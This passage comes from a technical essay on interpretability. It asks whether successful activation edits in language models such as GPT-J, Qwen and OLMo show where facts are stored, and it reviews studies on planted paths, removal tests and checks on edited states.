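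ROME can succeed in a layer that plays no part in recalling the fact, by opening a path that the model doesn't normally use. This is fine for someone who only wants a different answer, but it means that a successful edit doesn't show that the layer had stored the old fact.

### Where a fact is and where to change it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues had already found evidence of this mismatch in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* For 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, they made two measurements at a range of layers. To locate a fact, they added noise to the subject's name, restored the original feedforward outputs in five neighbouring layers, and recorded how much of the correct answer's probability this recovered. They then edited the fact with ROME and recorded the rewrite score. If ROME works by overwriting a stored fact, it should work best at the layers where restoration has the largest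 effect.

At layer 6, the default for ROME, the correlation between the restoration results and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the restoration results raised this only to 94.8%.

This comparison is less decisive because ROME averaged above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation between facts to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested four other tasks, including erasing and strengthening facts, with four editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Much more variation remained for the restoration results to explain, but they added at most 3.2 percentage points. The clearest positive relationship came from fine-tuning on a task designed to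 resemble the restoration experiment, in which the edited model had to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name.

Information may build up over many layers, and an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. The best layer for an edit is therefore poor evidence of where the model stores a fact. The same caution applies to inverse edits, some of which worked best in GPT-J before the feedforward layers had added much information about the subject.

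### Optimised edits at random locations

An optimiser with enough freedom may be able to find a successful edit at almost any location in a model. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned Llama model with 1,024 attention heads. They used an established method that selects the 16 heads whose outputs best distinguish true from false answers, then adds to each head's output the average difference between its outputs for true and false answers. They scored the model's answers to a set of misleading questions for both truthfulness and informativeness. These simple edits worked much better at the selected heads than at 16 sets of randomly chosen heads, which looks like good evidence that the selected heads encode truthfulness.

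Next, the researchers replaced the simple edits with ones trained to make truthful answers more likely. Training edits at the selected heads worked about as well as training them at all the heads, and training them at random heads often worked just as well. The researchers then trained edits at 24 single heads chosen at random, and five of these matched the fully trained model. None of the five heads was good at distinguishing true from false answers.

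Truthfulness in open-ended answers is a much broader behaviour than naming a musician's instrument, and may therefore be easier to steer from many places in the model. Still, the comparison suggests that a successful edit is weaker evidence about the model's own computation the harder researchers have optimised for success. The simple edits did distinguish the selected heads from random ones, but Wang and Veitch warn that even this could be misleading, because they used the same statistics to select the heads and to edit them.

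### Planted paths

Nobody knows the true mechanism in real models, so we can't easily tell how often edits to them work through unused paths. To get around this, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden paths in four models, ranging from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B. The paths stay inactive on all the test prompts, so the models behave as before, but an edit can activate them. Liu and Chen could then switch the paths off to see whether a successful edit depended on them. In one task the model chose between "is" and "are" to agree with a noun, and in the other between "he" and "she" after a word such as "king".

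Trained edits tended to use the planted paths. In the pronoun task, for the three designs that push neurons outside their natural range, 81% to 100% of distributed alignment search's successes came mainly through these paths. The share was 6% to 25% for a fourth design, which keeps every neuron within its range and makes only their combination unusual. For noun-verb agreement, where the models' own signal was stronger, the search mostly did not use the paths in GPT-2 but often used them in the larger models.

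Edits that were too large could activate the planted paths even when they weren't trained to do so. Liu and Chen found directions in the unmodified models, then applied them at 0.2 to 4 times their natural size in models with the paths present. In the three larger models, 31% to 63% of the successful pronoun edits relied mainly on the paths, again with the designs that push neurons out of range.

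The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. Liu and Chen held later feedforward neurons within the range they have in normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the edit's effect this removed. The answer depended heavily on activity outside that range in at most 0.8% of successful edits of the standard kinds. Qwen2.5-7B was an exception. When they barred the search from the most important directions in its state, about 30% of its successful edits on noun–verb agreement looked suspicious. The check caught 80% to 94% of the planted cases with out-of-range neurons, but at most 2.6% of those in which only the combination of activities was unusual.

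### How relation maps fare

Relation maps avoid some of these problems because their matrices come from the unedited model's derivatives, not from a search for changes that produce the desired answer. An inverse edit also acts on the hidden state, which was the safer location in the GPT-2 experiment. The low-rank inverse uses only directions to which the map responds, so no part of the edit is disconnected according to the map.

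But derivatives measure how the output would respond if a unit changed, whether or not that unit ever does change. The small network shows the consequence. The derivatives of its output with respect to the three hidden units are (0, 2, 1), so the inverse edit that raises the output from 1 to 5 is

change = 4 × (0, 2, 1)/5 = (0, 1.6, 0.8)

edited state = (1, 1.6, 1.8)

output = 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5

The edit doesn't change the disconnected unit, but 3.2 of the 4 points of change in the output come through the second unit, which is normally zero. The map is still perfectly faithful, since applying (0, 2, 1) to any natural state (x, 0, x) gives x, all of it from the third unit. High faithfulness and high edit success together therefore don't establish that the model normally uses the directions an edit changes. A simple check for GPT-J would be to measure how much its states for real musicians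 vary along each direction that an inverse edit changes.

Replacing the whole state provides better evidence. In GPT-2's feedforward layer, editing along the trained direction worked, but replacing the whole state failed. In GPT-J, inverse edits and whole-state replacement succeeded and failed at similar layers. Leakage to later tokens would produce some of this agreement, but not all of it, because vectors that directly encoded the answer followed a different pattern.

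Matching the result of replacing the full state doesn't show whether the edit changed only the instrument or the musician's whole identity, since replacing the full state changes both. Christ and colleagues found that the maps of different relations can be used in place of one another, so a successful edit also doesn't show that the model has a separate structure for the edited relation.

The size and tuning of the edits weaken the case further. The edits in GPT-J were longer than the length computed from the fitted map, and oversized edits activated planted paths in Liu and Chen's experiments. Choosing the layer and rank for edit success allows far less freedom than training a whole vector, but it still selects for success. Nobody has applied the same selection to random matrices to see how often their edits would succeed.

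GPT-J most plausibly computes answers in the way the map describes for relations such as a country's capital, where the map predicts the model's answers well and the edits also work. For the relation between a company and its chief executive, some edits succeeded even though the map rarely matched the model's answers, so there is little reason to think that GPT-J finds chief executives this way.

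Unedited output also provides some evidence. Rohweder and colleagues had OLMo-3-7B write freely about entities, without asking about any relation, and counted how often the text mentioned the object. They compared this with their readout of the subject state, which also ignores the relation. Across 14 relations, the more often the text mentioned the object, the more often the object was among the readout's top five words (a rank correlation of 0.57). The rates were 96% in the text and 71% in the readout for a city's country, and 11% and 1% for a person's father. The readout thus partly reflects what the model tends to write about an entity, but a correlation across relations can't show that the model generates the text from the directions that the readout uses.

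### When an edit fails

A failed edit is also ambiguous. In Liu and Chen's pronoun task, the choice between "he" and "she" depends on the noun, and they kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. Yet in Qwen2.5-7B, edits at the noun rarely changed the pronoun. These failures don't show that the model ignored the noun, since it needed the noun to answer correctly. It may have already copied the information from the noun to later tokens before the edited layer.

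Agarwal found this kind of timing for facts in four other models, so an edit that fails at layer 20 is no evidence about whether the model used the same directions at layer 5.

When an edit fails, replacing the whole subject state at the same layer helps to identify the cause. If inserting the real Cat Stevens state at "Davis" doesn't produce "guitar" either, the layer or position is wrong, and the failure isn't evidence against the map. If the real state works but the inverse edit doesn't, the problem is in the map, its inverse or the size of the edit. A poor inverse can ruin an edit even when the map is good, so a researcher should try several ranks and edit sizes before rejecting the map.

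If the edit still fails, we can reasonably conclude that this particular linear description doesn't capture how the model uses the subject state. The model may still get the answer from that state nonlinearly, or through directions that eight examples were too few to reveal.

### Removing the structure instead of changing it

Testing necessity requires removing the estimated structure from an ordinary run. Let the rows of V be perpendicular unit vectors along the map's strongest input directions, and let s̄ be the average subject state over many musicians. The state without its individual information along those directions is

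new state = s − VᵀV(s − s̄)

To test whether GPT-J needs the directions the instrument map uses, a researcher can replace the state's values along them with their averages. Using averages instead of zeros keeps the state closer to those the model normally produces. If GPT-J then no longer names the trumpet for Miles Davis but still gives the right birthplace, it needs those directions to name the instrument. The map uses 198 directions, and removing that many could damage any answer, so the researcher would have to compare the result with removing 198 random directions along which the states vary about as much. If GPT-J still names the trumpet, that would be evidence that it doesn't need the directions, but it might still normally use them, because another part of the model could supply the same information.

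No published study appears to have done this for inverted relation maps and facts stored in a model's weights. The closest experiment concerns facts stated in the prompt. In *Shared Relations, Specific Choices*, Shu (2026) gave GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B prompts stating, for example, that Lina is red and Niko is blue, then asked about one of them. In the middle layers, the state at the question contains a component that depends on whether the two colours match and changes little with which person the question is about. Shu removed this component, then inserted a direction of matched length estimated from prompts with other names. In all three models, this brought the preference for the right answer closer to its original value than inserting a random direction of the same length or the reversed direction did.

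The effects were tiny. The advantage over a random direction, measured in the scores a model assigns to words, was about 0.0002 in GPT-2 Small, 0.005 in Qwen and 0.009 in Llama. A difference of 0.009 changes the odds between two words by less than 1%. Removing half of the component slightly weakened the preference for the right answer in Qwen but strengthened it in Llama. Whether the vector helped also depended on the prompt. At the same strength, it helped Qwen choose between orange and purple but hindered it with red and blue. The component affects the output, but these results are not evidence that the models need it to answer correctly.

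*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026), which also studies relations stated in the prompt, reports that two directions of the hidden state form a grid. Each cell corresponds to one entity and one relation, in the order they appear. Moving the state to another cell changes which attribute the model predicts. This result is more specific than a single successful edit because the grid predicts the outcome for every cell, but the experiment still tests sufficiency.

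A well-controlled removal test compares the removed set with random sets that resemble it. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) uses a design that would suit relation maps. It selects the attention heads most sensitive to the relation on four-fifths of the data and removes their contribution on the remaining fifth. For comparison, it removes 20 random sets with the same number of heads in each layer and matched contributions. Testing on separate data keeps the selection from inflating the result, and the matching ensures that heads don't look important merely because their contributions are large.

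### Checking the edited state

The simplest control for the size of an edit is a random edit of equal length, as in the earlier experiment with concept hierarchies. This control is less useful against the interpretability illusion, because a random direction is unlikely to activate an unused path that a calculated or trained direction would.

Another option is to check whether the edited state resembles a natural one. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention produce states outside the natural distribution. This is sometimes harmless because the difference doesn't affect later layers, but in other cases it activates paths that the model doesn't normally use. Distance from natural states doesn't reliably distinguish these cases. In Liu and Chen's pronoun task, successful edits that depended on a planted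 path were, if anything, closer to natural states than genuine edits were, perhaps because the path allowed a small change to alter the decision.

Their check on later neurons did better. Among successful edits, it ranked an edit that used an out-of-range planted path above a genuine edit 82% to 100% of the time, but it was unreliable when only the combination of neurons was unusual. To apply the check to GPT-J, a researcher would record the later neurons' activity for many real guitarists, then keep their activity within that range while running the edited Miles Davis prompt. If the model still answered "guitar", the edit would be more likely to work through the model's usual computation.

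The best evidence that a model uses a linear structure for facts comes from one-layer transformers that Ravfogel and colleagues trained on random facts. Edits calculated from linear readouts changed the intended attribute and left the others mostly unchanged. The researchers then froze the trained model, invented new facts, and used the readouts to calculate subject vectors encoding those facts. The frozen layers retrieved many of the new facts, so they must extract attributes from the subject vector instead of storing each fact separately.

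The mistakes the models made without any editing also fit this account. When the hidden state was too small to hold all the facts, 78% to 84% of the errors were other attributes of the right subject, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. The subject vector had supplied several attributes, and the model had output the wrong one. Ravfogel and colleagues tested these mechanisms causally only in their small models, and describe their evidence from large pretrained models as correlational.
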